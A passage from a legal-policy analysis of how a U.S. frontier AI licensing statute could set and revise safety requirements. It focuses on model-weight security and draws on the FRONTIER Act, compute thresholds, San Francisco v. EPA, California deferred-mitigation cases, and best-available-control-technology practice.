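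A rule that no more than twenty employees may copy a developer's weights would be clear. A court would probably let the regulator adopt it on the prediction that giving fewer people access leaves fewer chances for theft. But if the regulator then went ten years without checking whether the cap worked, the rule would be open to Bechtel's challenge. The statute can prevent this by making the regulator collect evidence and publish its findings on each major requirement at fixed intervals. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would supply some of the data by requiring developers to report unauthorized access to weights within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred. Successful thefts may be too rare to prove much, so the regulator would also need results from simulated attacks.

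### The FRONTIER Act's benchmark

The FRONTIER Act's safety standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation." The July U.S. House text defines this as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. Independent verification organizations (IVOs) would apply the standard to the largest developers.

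The bill defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as helping to make a weapon with information that is not public, or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Smaller incidents would not count, even if their combined harm exceeded these figures. The definition also covers risk from a developer's "storage" of a model, so an assessor could include the danger that someone steals poorly protected weights and uses them in an attack.

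One natural reading of the benchmark is that a model passes if its total expected benefits exceed its total expected catastrophic harms, with each benefit and harm weighted by its probability. A model with $300 billion in expected benefits and a 1 percent chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster would pass, because its expected harm is $100 billion. The definition sets no maximum risk, so a more useful model is allowed to impose a larger one.

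The benchmark also does not clearly require cheap precautions. If the developer in this example could halve the chance of disaster by spending $50 million on access controls, the expected saving would be $50 billion, but the model already passes without them. The benchmark compares total benefit with total risk. For a license condition, it is usually more useful to compare the cost of one more precaution with the risk it would remove. The benchmark does rule out a model whose expected catastrophic harm exceeds its expected benefits, but few developers would admit that their model fits that description.

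An assessor would also struggle to do the calculation. One competent IVO might put the chance of that $10 trillion disaster at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 10,000, with little past experience to show who is closer. The expected harm is $100 billion on the first estimate and $1 billion on the second, so a model with $20 billion in benefits would fail the first assessment and pass the second. The benefits are uncertain too, and the developer has most of the information about them. The definition also leaves unclear whether the developer's profits count, how to compare lives with money, and whether to include benefits that a safer model would have provided anyway.

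The benchmark's advantage is that it names no technology, so it will not become obsolete. It would probably survive a nondelegation challenge, since it gives more direction than "public interest." But the Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's license on finding that models the IVO verified did not meet the benchmark, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. The danger is that an official could reach that finding by replacing one defensible probability with another.

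Congress could narrow the standard by listing what an assessor must consider:

- how many people the harm could reach, and whether anyone could reverse it;
- what the model would let an attacker do that existing public tools do not;
- how much of the benefit would remain if the developer added further safeguards;
- what each further safeguard would cost, and the evidence that it works.

A list of factors forces the assessor to address each one and lets a court check whether the assessor did. But it doesn't set the weight of each factor, so the assessor could discuss all four and still reach almost any result. Ranking the aims would limit the assessor more. Nuclear law has such a ranking. The Atomic Energy Act requires "adequate protection" of the public, and in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987) the D.C. Circuit held that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may not consider cost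 in deciding what adequate protection requires. The Commission may consider cost only when it requires safety measures beyond that level.

An AI statute could likewise require every license holder to keep catastrophic risk below a ceiling, whatever the model's benefits, and then to adopt further precautions whose cost is reasonable for the risk they remove. Under the weight-security condition, a developer would first have to withstand a stated class of attacker, such as a well-funded criminal group. It could object to the cost only of measures beyond that. The regulator would still have to estimate risks, and the Atomic Energy Act does not define "adequate protection" numerically. But an official could no longer use the model's commercial promise to justify weak security.

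### Moving the coverage threshold

Federal bills generally determine which models to cover by the number of computing operations used in training. A developer can estimate this number before training starts and a regulator can check it against records, but they can't do the same for a model's danger. The number is only a proxy for danger, and it becomes a weaker one as developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations. If better methods halved the operations needed for a given capability every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take a sixteenth of that in four years. A developer could then build an equally dangerous model that a fixed threshold of 10^26 wouldn't cover.

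The FRONTIER Act sets the initial threshold at 10^26 and lets the Under Secretary raise it by regulation but not lower it. The same rule applies to the revenue and spending thresholds that determine which developers have the heavier duties. The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the conclusion and its basis. Any increase takes effect no sooner than 180 days after final publication and applies only to later obligations.

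The bill's criteria do not fit this one-way power. Under them, the Under Secretary must choose the level that best covers models and developers presenting catastrophic risk and leaves out the rest, taking account of advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency. If an advance in algorithms made smaller models dangerous, the Under Secretary would have to lower the threshold to meet the criteria, but the bill only allows increases. The 180-day delay is also odd, because companies need time to prepare for new duties, and an increase can only release them from duties.

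There is a case for letting the regulator raise the threshold but not lower it. As computing gets cheaper, many companies may pass 10^26 with harmless models, and the regulator should be able to exempt them. A small company below the threshold would also know that no official could bring it under the law, whether out of caution or hostility. But an increase-only rule could seriously harm the security of model weights. The bill puts the duty to protect weights in the frontier AI framework, which only large developers must write. A company that trained a dangerous model but had spent only $400 million on AI, short of the $1 billion that makes a developer large, would have to report a theft of its weights, but the framework provision would not require it to prevent one.

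The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the Hawley-Blumenthal bill (S. 2938), also starts at 10^26 but allows a change in either direction. The Secretary of Energy may propose a new definition of an advanced system, which could replace the computing test with one based on capabilities. The new definition takes effect only after Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it, which, like an ordinary bill, must pass both houses and be signed by the President or survive a veto. The bill sets no criteria for the new definition and no deadline for Congress to vote.

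This gives the regulator very little discretion, but it leaves the old number in force whenever Congress is busy or divided. The bill also requires the Secretary to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight that accounts for improvements in algorithmic efficiency, and to update it every year. The Secretary could therefore report every year that the threshold is too high without being able to lower it. A guaranteed vote within, say, 60 days would help. Congress could also reverse the default, so that the new definition takes effect unless Congress enacts a resolution against it.

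The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, sets a lower threshold. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines advanced AI as systems trained with 10^25 operations or more. Work on these systems would stop immediately and not resume until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A company would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that developers would have to submit plans before development and obtain final approval before public deployment. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought the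 bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

If the computing needed for a given capability halves every year, a starting threshold of 10^25 rather than 10^26 delays the same problem by a little over three years. After that, much depends on who may change the threshold. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the outline published by Sanders and Casar, has neither a computing figure nor a procedure for revising one. If only Congress could change the definition, the bill would share the main weakness of S. 2938. If the department's Secretary could redefine "advanced AI" without stated criteria, the Secretary could decide almost alone which companies needed permission to operate.

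The bill also uses tests that do not depend on computing power. Casar described a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics," which according to Roll Call include the ability to deceive humans, to modify their own functions or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Such tests could catch a small but dangerous model. They also raise the problem in *Issaquah*, because a developer may not know in advance whether its model will qualify. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, but it does not specify the domains or which humans to compare the system with. S. 2938 has similar wording, but uses it mainly to define what the Secretary should study. Courts demand the most clarity from criminal laws, and the Sanders-Casar bill carries prison terms of up to 20 years.

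The FRONTIER Act's design would be the easiest of the three to repair. Congress could replace the power to "increase" the thresholds with a power to "change" them, which would let the Under Secretary follow the criteria already in the bill. To keep that power from reaching ordinary software companies, Congress could limit the thresholds to a range, such as 10^24 to 10^27 operations, and require legislation to go outside it. It could also let the regulator cover a model below the threshold if the model matched covered ones on a published test of a listed dangerous capability. A decision to cover a particular model would be more likely to require an individual hearing than a change to the threshold would.

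The 180-day delay would then have a purpose, because a lower threshold would cover companies that had never had to comply. Six months is a reasonable time to prepare for most duties. Weight security is harder to postpone because someone could steal the model on the first day. Congress could require newly covered developers to meet a short list of basic protections within 30 days and the full weight-security condition by the end of the six months.

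## Choosing the form of each safety requirement

Once a statute authorizes security conditions, the regulator has to write them. The form it chooses largely determines who decides what counts as enough protection, and when. The weight-security condition could take any of these forms:

- A prescribed measure: "The holder shall encrypt stored weights with an algorithm on the regulator's list and have two employees approve each copy."
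- A performance requirement: "The holder's defenses shall withstand a yearly simulated attack by ten professional hackers with 30 days and a budget of $1 million."
- A plan-based requirement: "The holder shall write a plan for preventing theft of its weights, follow it, and update it every year and after every break-in."
- An end-result requirement: "The holder shall not allow anyone to steal its weights."

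With a prescribed measure, the regulator uses most of its discretion when it writes the condition. An inspector then only has to check the algorithm and the approval records, which leaves little room to favor one company. But the measure becomes outdated, and a developer can follow the wording while defeating the purpose, for example by having two employees approve a thousand copies at once without checking any of them.

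A performance requirement, such as withstanding a $1 million attack, lets the developer replace its encryption without asking for approval. The regulator chooses the attacker's strength and the test method, and if it publishes both in advance, there is little left to dispute at enforcement. The requirement lasts longer than a list of algorithms, but the regulator would still have to revise the test, because $1 million will buy a stronger attack as AI agents do more of the work. Passing shows only that one team failed to break in, and a developer can make that more likely by cutting off most staff access during the test month or hiring a friendly team.

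Under a plan-based requirement, the developer writes its own security plan. The regulator then uses its discretion to judge whether the plan is good enough and whether the developer followed it. Without criteria for that judgment, the requirement is as vague as one that calls for "adequate measures." A plan can keep pace with new attacks because the people who run the systems write it. But a developer that fears enforcement may fill its plan with promises to "consider" safeguards "where appropriate," which are almost impossible to break.

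An end-result requirement, such as that model weights not be stolen, never goes out of date, and the regulator decides almost nothing when writing it. The regulator instead exercises discretion later, when it chooses which thefts to punish and how severely. A careless developer complies if no thief has targeted it, while a careful one that loses its weights to a foreign intelligence service does not. The requirement also gives developers a reason to keep poor logs, since without good ones they may never learn of a theft they would have to answer for.

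### San Francisco v. EPA

The Supreme Court ruled on end-result requirements in *City and County of San Francisco v. Environmental Protection Agency*, decided on March 4, 2025. San Francisco's Oceanside plant treats sewage and discharges into the Pacific, and heavy rain can make it release untreated sewage. According to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *San Francisco v. EPA* (2025), regulators had renewed the plant's permit for years without controversy. In 2019 they added two terms, one prohibiting any discharge that contributed to a violation of a water quality standard and the other prohibiting treatment or discharges that created "pollution, contamination, or nuisance" as California law defines them. Neither term specified what the city had to build or how much of any pollutant it could release. The city lost before the EPA's appeals board and a divided Ninth Circuit panel, then won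 five to four in the Supreme Court.

A permit can still require its holder to follow specified practices. Eight justices rejected the city's broadest argument, that the relevant provision of the Clean Water Act authorizes only effluent limitations, which restrict the quantity, rate or concentration of what a holder discharges. But Justice Samuel Alito's majority held that the EPA may not make a permit holder responsible for the quality of the water that receives its discharge. The Act allows "any more stringent limitation" needed to meet water quality standards, and the majority read "limitation" as a restriction imposed from outside that specifies what the holder must do. A term that requires only clean water does not qualify, because it leaves the holder to work out how to achieve it.

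The majority also relied on history. Before 1972, federal law held polluters liable when the water fell below standard, and Congress replaced that system with direct restrictions on discharges. The Act's permit shield, which treats a holder that meets its permit as meeting the statute, supported the same conclusion. The shield would mean little if the permit made the holder responsible for the condition of the ocean. Alito wrote, in a passage quoted in Daily Journal's *Supreme Court limits EPA authority over water quality standards*, that a holder obeying every specific term could still face "crushing penalties." The Act also has no method for dividing responsibility among the dozens or hundreds of sources that may discharge into the same water. Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025) adds that liability does not depend on fault, and that penalties can grow by up to $25,000 a day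 while a change in water quality goes unnoticed for months.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett dissented, joined by Justices Sotomayor, Kagan and Jackson. According to Ballotpedia's *City and County of San Francisco v. Environmental Protection Agency*, she called the majority's reading of "limitation" "wrong as a matter of ordinary English," because people often set a limit and let the recipient decide how to meet it. Specific limits had not prevented scum and toilet paper from floating in Mission Creek, so she thought the EPA needed general terms as a backstop. A permit holder could challenge a term that was too vague as arbitrary under the APA. She also warned that the EPA often lacks the information to write specific limits, and that without general terms it might delay or refuse permits. The majority replied, according to the National Law Review, that the cities and other permit holders supporting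 San Francisco were "better positioned than the dissent to judge what is good for them."

Regulators then had to replace required outcomes with specific instructions. The San Francisco Bay Regional Water Quality Control Board's *Addendum to Tentative Order for discharges of groundwater to surface waters* (2025) proposed deleting the end-result terms from a permit for treated groundwater. The board considered whether these discharges could realistically violate each of the region's water quality objectives. It found that they could for selenium and mercury, and the permit limited how much of each a holder could discharge. For color, floating material and dissolved oxygen, the board concluded that existing treatment of the covered discharges was enough. It required monitoring for salinity because groundwater near some former salt ponds might be saltier. It kept one prohibition under California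 law alone, where federal enforcement remedies do not apply.

In April 2026 the Oregon Court of Appeals let the state's regulator renew a permit without its "cause or contribute" term. An environmental group had argued that removing the term violated the Clean Water Act's ban on weakening a permit at renewal. Stoel Rives' *Oregon Court of Appeals Confirms Removal of Receiving Water Limits* reports that the court disagreed because the permit still contained enforceable limits on the discharge itself.

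Holders of older permits have had less success removing such terms. San Francisco Baykeeper, an environmental group, had sued Sunnyvale and Mountain View over bacteria from their storm drains. After the Supreme Court's decision, the cities asked Judge Edward Davila to reconsider earlier rulings against them. He refused in May 2025 because they could not challenge the validity of permit terms in an enforcement suit (Bloomberg Law, *California Cities Denied Reconsideration in Water Pollution Suit*, 2025). Jansma, a defense lawyer, asks in *Did CCSF Actually Change Anything?* (2026) whether the Supreme Court's ruling has any real force if courts keep enforcing terms that exceed the EPA's authority, and expects an appeal to resolve the conflict.

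The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2026) shows how an end-result term works in an enforcement case. After a trial, Judge Davila found that both cities had made good-faith efforts to comply, and that the leaking sewers Baykeeper had blamed were not a significant source of the bacteria. The cities were still liable because the permit regulated what left their drains, regardless of where it came from. Another term required them to "effectively prohibit" anything but stormwater from entering the drains. The judge interpreted that phrase using a dictionary and the transcript of a public hearing. The maximum penalty under that term alone was over $86 million for each city. The ruling's closing order imposes $1,178,400 on each, although its introduction states that Baykeeper had not shown penalties were appropriate.

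The cities' new permit, in effect from July 2022, kept the "cause or contribute" term but listed steps for controlling bacteria that would count as compliance. The cities had taken those steps, so Davila found no violation of that term under the new permit. An AI license can likewise pair a broad duty with a list of measures that satisfy it.

### What the case means for an AI license

*San Francisco* interprets the Clean Water Act, not the Constitution, so Congress could let an AI regulator impose end-result terms, subject to the usual requirement of fair notice. In Holland & Knight's (2025) view, due process concerns about enormous penalties heavily influenced the majority, but the holding concerns what Congress authorized the EPA to do. Nossaman's *City and County of San Francisco vs. EPA* points out that states may still be able to use end-result terms under their own laws. Congress should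 authorize these terms expressly, because a developer would cite *San Francisco* if the statute authorized only "limitations."

Some of the majority's reasons for rejecting end-result terms apply better to AI than others do. Assigning responsibility is easier for stolen weights than for a polluted bay, since the developer and perhaps a cloud provider hold the only copies. Assigning it under a condition against "contributing to a cyberattack" would be much harder, because an attacker might use models from five companies. The majority also relied on the EPA's expertise in working out what a holder should do. A new AI regulator will often know less than the developer, which makes Barrett's warning about delay more serious. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Misses the Reality of EPA Clean Water Act Permits* predicts less protective permits because agencies cannot write specific terms for every holder.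 An AI regulator with four license holders would have time to do so, but it might not know which terms to write.

A theft is more useful as a trigger for action than as a violation in itself. The license could require a developer to report the theft, find out how it happened and correct the weakness, but allow a fine only if the developer had also broken a more specific term. Congress could add a permit shield, which would protect developers that met their specific terms from penalties under the statute's general safety duty. The shield should exclude weaknesses that the developer knew about and hid. A developer may be unable to challenge a term's validity once someone sues to enforce it, so the statute should provide a clear opportunity to challenge it when the regulator issues the license.

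### Safeguards to be approved later

A regulator that does not yet know what to require may want to issue the license first and settle the details later. California courts have worked out when this is acceptable. The California Environmental Quality Act requires public agencies, before approving a project, to study its environmental effects and adopt feasible measures to mitigate the significant ones. Opponents often sue when an agency puts off choosing those measures, a practice called deferred mitigation.

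In *Sundstrom v. County of Mendocino* (1988), the county approved a private sewage treatment plant on condition that the owner later study its effects on water and soil and adopt whatever measures the study recommended, subject to approval by county staff. The California Court of Appeal rejected this because the county had approved the project before learning what harm it might do. The later study would also have taken place largely out of public view.

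*Sacramento Old City Association v. City Council* (1991) allowed a more limited kind of deferral. Sacramento had approved a larger convention center and an office tower that would worsen downtown parking. It had committed itself to solving the problem and listed several possible remedies, but had not chosen among them. The court accepted this approach where mitigation is known to be feasible but planning the details early is impractical, provided that the agency commits itself to measures that will satisfy "specific performance criteria articulated at the time of project approval."

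A target is not enough if nobody knows how to reach it. In *Communities for a Better Environment v. City of Richmond* (2010), the city approved changes to a Chevron oil refinery and gave the company a year to submit a plan for preventing any net increase in greenhouse gas emissions. The city listed some possible measures but had not assessed whether they would work. The court held that the city should have delayed the approval until the measures were properly developed and the public could examine them. California's guidelines now require an agency that leaves the details of mitigation for later to commit itself to the mitigation, adopt specific performance standards and identify types of action that can feasibly meet them.

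An AI license that requires "weight-security safeguards to be approved later" gives the reviewing official as much discretion as one that requires "adequate measures." If the developer has already paid for a training run that it cannot use without approval, it is in a weak position. The regulator may also hesitate to refuse approval, since refusal would waste the investment.

A better clause would set the standard when the regulator issues the license. It could require defenses that withstand the published simulated attack, list access controls and secure hardware as feasible ways to meet the standard, and leave only how to choose and arrange those measures for later. It should also prohibit the developer from creating or receiving the weights until the regulator approves those details, since approval just before release would come too late.

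California's rule does not bind a federal AI regulator, and applying *Richmond* strictly could stop frontier development. If no known safeguard can reliably keep out the most capable foreign intelligence services, a regulator that required one could not license anyone. Congress would have to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. If Congress accepted it, the license should state which attackers the safeguards are meant to stop, rather than promise full protection through an unwritten plan.

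### From standards to rules

Legal scholars distinguish between rules and standards. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while courts or agencies decide much of what a standard requires afterward (Kaplow 1992, *Rules Versus Standards*). A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Rules take more work to write, but they are easier for people to follow and for officials to apply. Kaplow concludes that a rule is more likely to be worth the extra work when it will govern the same kind of conduct many times.

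Standards seem to suit frontier AI in general, because the handful of developers may have very different systems. Clear rules are better suited to routine steps in controlling access to model weights, such as approving a copy, because a developer may make these decisions thousands of times a day and a single mistake can be irreversible. A standard can then cover unusual threats to the weights.

Diver (1983), in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, compares ways of keeping unsafe pilots out of airliners. A ban on pilots over sixty is easy to understand and apply, but it grounds healthy pilots and leaves unfit younger ones flying. A ban on pilots who pose "an unreasonable risk" fits the purpose, but nobody can be sure whom it covers. Detailed medical criteria may fit the purpose better than the age limit but be hard to apply. Diver therefore judges a rule by whether its wording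 is clear, whether it is easy to apply and whether it produces the results its makers want. A requirement that lists encryption algorithms is clear and easy to apply, but it can suddenly stop serving its purpose.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung, Carlier and colleagues, 2024) recommends changing the mix of principles and rules over time. Policymakers would first require developers to follow high-level safety principles, while a regulator that is urgently building its expertise supervises them closely. As practices mature, the regulator would probably rely more on specific rules. This approach avoids writing poorly understood methods into law, but it gives the regulator the most discretion when it has the least experience. A drafter could limit that discretion by requiring the regulator to publish each interpretation of a principle, apply it to every developer in the same position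 and decide every two years which principles are ready to become rules.

In *Leashes, Not Guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue for plan-based duties, which they call management-based regulation. They argue that AI systems vary so much and change so quickly that fixed barriers will often be in the wrong place. They would have companies analyze the risks of their own systems, set up procedures to manage them and keep monitoring the results. The leash in the title stands for letting a system explore while a person stays responsible for it. Coglianese and Crum expect that someone will still have to check that companies are managing their systems.

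It is natural to place such duties on the company because much of the danger comes from how it operates. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, observe that experts still disagree about which properties make a model dangerous and how to measure them. Some risks, such as a failure to detect an insider who is sabotaging safety systems, have little to do with a model's properties. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range of possible duties, from publishing information to oversight as intensive as that of nuclear plants, without endorsing a particular point on it. In between, a company might have to adopt risk management protocols or appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board.

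### Whether plans let companies write their own law

The main objection to plan-based duties is that the company chooses the promises it will have to keep. Developers' voluntary safety frameworks give some evidence of this problem. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) found that companies used different thresholds for similar dangers. Meta's framework called for safeguards only when a model had every capability needed for a threat, while OpenAI or Anthropic might act on partial signs. Two companies could therefore test similar models and reach opposite conclusions while each complying with its own framework.

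Competition can also lead developers to weaken their commitments. The Anthropic policy that Ayobami examined allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival reached or approached a dangerous capability without adequate protection. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the accompanying model report, despite publicly committing to report capabilities and limitations. By mid-2026, ARI, which advocates binding standards, said each of the three leading developers had walked back or worked around its own safety commitments over the previous two years.

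These episodes are good evidence against relying on a company's plan alone, but weaker evidence against legally required plans, because the frameworks were voluntary and no regulator had to approve changes. Some revisions are also desirable, since a developer should be able to drop a safeguard that does not work. Anthropic would have much less reason for its competition clause if the law held its American rivals to the same minimum, though the law might not cover foreign rivals.

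The rules should make it harder for a developer to weaken its safety plan than to strengthen it. A developer could improve its defenses at once, but would have to give the regulator evidence and 60 days' notice before relaxing them. The regulator could reject the change only if it showed that the change would breach a published minimum or leave a specified risk without an effective safeguard. The July text of the FRONTIER Act includes part of this structure, because it would have the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for each developer's framework. An outside assessor could check whether the developer followed its plan, but the license should state what the plan has to achieve.

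Bank regulation offers a way to combine a common test with individual plans. Ayobami explains that before the 2008 financial crisis, banks designed the economic scenarios for their own stress tests. After Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, the Federal Reserve supplied the scenarios, but banks could still use their own models to project the losses. An AI regulator could likewise publish several attack scenarios every year, such as a bribed engineer or a compromised software supplier. Each developer would explain how its plan would defeat each attack and test the explanation where possible. The regulator would have to use the same scenarios for every developer, and no developer could choose only the attacks it was ready for.

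### A choice for each part of the condition

The regulator can choose a different form for each part of the weight-security condition and change it as knowledge improves. Engineers agree on some basic protections, even where no test can show exactly how much they reduce the risk. For newer threats, engineers may have neither a reliable test nor an accepted defense. Best-available-practice standards, which rise with the best measures already shown to work, can supplement any of these forms. The table omits an end-result requirement because a theft should normally trigger reporting and investigation, with fines reserved for breaches of more specific terms.

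| Can a test measure the protection? | Do experts agree on what works? | Suitable form | Example for model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Performance requirement, with listed measures that count as compliance | End a departing employee's access within one hour; using a listed access-control system counts as compliance |
| Yes | No | Performance requirement | Withstand a published simulated attack by any lawful means |
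| No | Yes | Prescribed measure | Have two employees approve each copy of the weights |
| No | No | Plan-based requirement with a fixed minimum | Plan for an insider working for a foreign state, with access logs as the minimum |

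## Tying requirements to the best available practice

A best-available-practice standard lets a duty become stricter without a new statute, because the regulator determines what the best proven protection currently is.

American pollution law ties requirements to the best available practice in two ways. In areas with clean air, regulators choose the best control separately for each large plant when its owner applies to build or expand it. For toxic air pollutants, the EPA sets one standard for a whole industry. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the Clean Air Act* (2026) explains that the limit for existing major plants must at least match the average of the best-performing 12 percent, or of the best five if the industry has fewer than 30 plants. At least every eight years, the EPA must consider whether "developments in practices, processes,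 or control technologies" justify a revision.

### Choosing the best control for one plant

The Clean Air Act requires new and expanded plants in clean-air areas to meet an emissions limit called "best available control technology." The definition quoted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Alaska Department of Environmental Conservation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004) calls for "the maximum degree of reduction" that the regulator finds achievable for that plant, after considering energy, environmental and economic effects.

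The regulator, often a state agency, commonly uses a "top-down" method from a 1990 draft EPA manual. Maine DEP, Maine's environmental agency, summarizes it in five steps. The regulator has some discretion at each step and should leave a record of how it used it:

1. Identify every available control. Connecticut DEEP, that state's environmental agency, sends applicants to an EPA database and to other plants' permits. The regulator decides how far to look beyond the industry, and records the controls it found and where it searched.
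2. Drop the technically infeasible ones. The regulator has to distinguish a control that cannot work at this plant from one that is merely difficult, and give a reason for each one it drops.
3. Rank the rest by effectiveness. This leaves little discretion if engineers can measure every control in the same unit, such as the percentage of pollution removed. The record is the ranking and the data behind it.
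4. Weigh costs and side effects, starting with the most effective control. That control stays unless the applicant shows, and the regulator agrees, that it is not achievable at this plant. The regulator has the most discretion here, because it decides how much cost is too much. It should record the cost per ton of pollution removed and what similar plants pay.
5. Select the most effective remaining control and write the limit. The regulator still chooses how close the limit should come to the control's best performance, and explains the number in the permit.

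Starting with the strictest control makes the applicant justify each step down to a weaker one, instead of making the regulator justify each step up. The Clean Air Act does not require this top-down method. INGAA's *Options for Addressing EPA's Best Available Control Technology Top-Down Policy*, a gas pipeline industry study, points out that the EPA adopted it internally in 1988 without public comment. Congress could avoid that complaint by writing the five steps into an AI statute, which would also prevent the regulator from switching to a more convenient method for a particular developer.

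The Clean Air Act duty applies when an owner builds or modifies a plant, so an unchanged plant can keep its old controls for decades. AI developers replace their models much more often, and each new model could trigger a new choice of safeguards. The regulator would also need to set a date to review the safeguards on older models that are still worth stealing.

### Who checks the choice

The *Alaska* case began when Cominco, the owner of the Red Dog zinc mine, wanted to increase production by 40 percent and needed more power from diesel generators. One available control, which injects ammonia or urea into the exhaust, would cut nitrogen oxide emissions by 90 percent. Cominco preferred to modify the engines, which would cut those emissions by 30 percent. Cominco estimated that the stronger control would cost $5,643 per ton of pollution removed, but the state calculated $1,586 to $2,279 from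 the company's data. In May 1999 the state called the stronger control technically and economically feasible.

The state proposed the weaker control anyway, because Cominco had offered to fit it to all seven of the mine's generators. After federal agencies objected to that trade, the state argued instead in September that the stronger control imposed "a disproportionate cost." The EPA suggested examining how the cost would affect the mine, but Cominco declined to supply financial data, citing confidentiality. The state conceded that it had not judged the mine's profitability or competitiveness, but then approved the weaker control partly to protect the mine's "world competitiveness."

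The EPA blocked the permit and the construction, and the Supreme Court upheld its orders, five to four. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's majority held that a state makes the first choice, but the EPA may stop construction if that choice is unreasonable under the statute's criteria. In court, the EPA has to prove that the choice was unreasonable. The words "maximum" and "achievable" limited the state's discretion, and Congress had worried that companies would play states off against each other to get weaker controls. The state could still try again with a better record.

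The five steps made a poorly supported decision easy to detect, though they did not prevent it. The state had written that the control was affordable, then that it was not, and no new facts explained the change. The case also suggests that AI licensing rules should not let a developer avoid a safeguard by calling it too expensive while withholding its cost data.

No agency would oversee a federal AI regulator the way the EPA oversees state permitting agencies. Courts could review the regulator's decisions, but a developer that received a lenient security condition would not sue, and its rivals might never learn about it. Congress could let another agency with security expertise read the full record and object within 30 days. The regulator would then have to answer the objection in writing before issuing the license.

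### The European alternative

The European Union makes most of the technical decision once for each industry. Under its Industrial Emissions Directive, the European Commission collects data from national governments, companies and environmental groups, then publishes conclusions on the best available techniques. The conclusions include the emission levels that plants achieve with those techniques, usually as a range because results vary from plant to plant. National authorities then have four years to update permits and make sure plants comply, but they may not prescribe a specific technology.

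Authorities often set limits at the lax end of the range, according to the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1785* (2024), which revised the system. They must now set the strictest limit that each plant can achieve with the best available techniques. If the range were 50 to 100 units and a plant could reach 60, its permit could no longer allow 100. An authority may set a limit above the range only if the plant's location, local environment or technical characteristics would make the cost of compliance disproportionate to the environmental benefit. It must publish its reasons and reassess the exception at least every four years. Member states have until July 1, 2026 to put the revision into national law, according to the European Parliament's summary.

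This leaves less for an official to decide in each permit, and competitors start from the same numbers. It also gives more influence to whoever shapes the sector-wide conclusions, and companies hold much of the data. According to EU Monitor, a 2020 evaluation found that the directive was generally effective at controlling pollution, though its effect on innovation was harder to assess. The 2024 revision, which describes the older system as "not dynamic enough," creates a center to study new techniques and lets authorities relax some requirements for up to 30 months while a plant tests one.

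An AI regulator could use the same structure for part of the weight-security condition. It might conclude that well-defended developers detect a simulated intruder within 2 to 12 hours, and then give each developer the shortest detection deadline its systems can meet. A developer with unusual hardware could receive a longer deadline, with written reasons and an expiry date.

### A worked example for model weights

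Suppose a developer wants a license for a model that customers will use over the internet. With only basic protections, the chance that someone steals the weights in a given year is 10 percent. The developer could add any of four measures. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Measure | Share of theft risk removed | Yearly cost | Cost per percentage point removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline storage: keep the weights on machines with no network connection | 95% | $40 million | $4.2 million |
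| Secure hardware: decrypt the weights only inside protected chips | 80% | $120 million | $15 million |
| Upload limits: cap outgoing data so that copying the weights would take months | 60% | $30 million | $5 million |
| Staff monitoring: screen employees and flag unusual access | 30% | $6 million | $2 million |

At step 1, the developer might omit secure hardware because no AI company has used it for a model that large. The regulator could add it if banks or the military use it to protect comparable systems.

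Step 2 rules out offline storage because customers could not reach the model, although it would remain feasible for an unreleased model. The developer might argue that secure hardware is also infeasible because the chips will be scarce for six months. The shortage is a reason to set a later deadline, and the regulator should say so in the record.

Step 3 puts secure hardware first, upload limits second and staff monitoring third.

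At step 4, secure hardware would remove eight of the ten percentage points of risk at an average cost of $15 million each. If the regulator had published a ceiling of $20 million per point, the measure would pass. But the developer could reply that upload limits would remove six points for $30 million, so secure hardware would remove only two more for another $90 million, or $45 million each. Both calculations are correct, so unless the regulator says in advance which one the ceiling applies to, it can use the average cost to impose the measure on a company it dislikes and the additional cost to excuse a company it favors.

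If the ceiling applies to average cost, step 5 selects secure hardware. The license would require protection at least that strong, but the developer could use another arrangement if it proved that the protection was as strong. If upload limits and staff monitoring worked independently, together they would remove 72 percent of the original risk (1 − 0.4 × 0.7) for $36 million a year, while secure hardware would remove 80 percent for $120 million. The regulator should consider such combinations from step 1, since a developer can use several safeguards at once.

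The risk-reduction figures are the weakest part of the exercise because they rest on expert judgment, whereas engineers at the Red Dog mine could measure the exhaust. If secure hardware removed only 50 percent of the risk, it would rank below upload limits and cost $24 million per point, which is over the ceiling. A developer that wanted to avoid using secure hardware would need only a credible expert to support the lower figure.

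### How well the review schedules have worked

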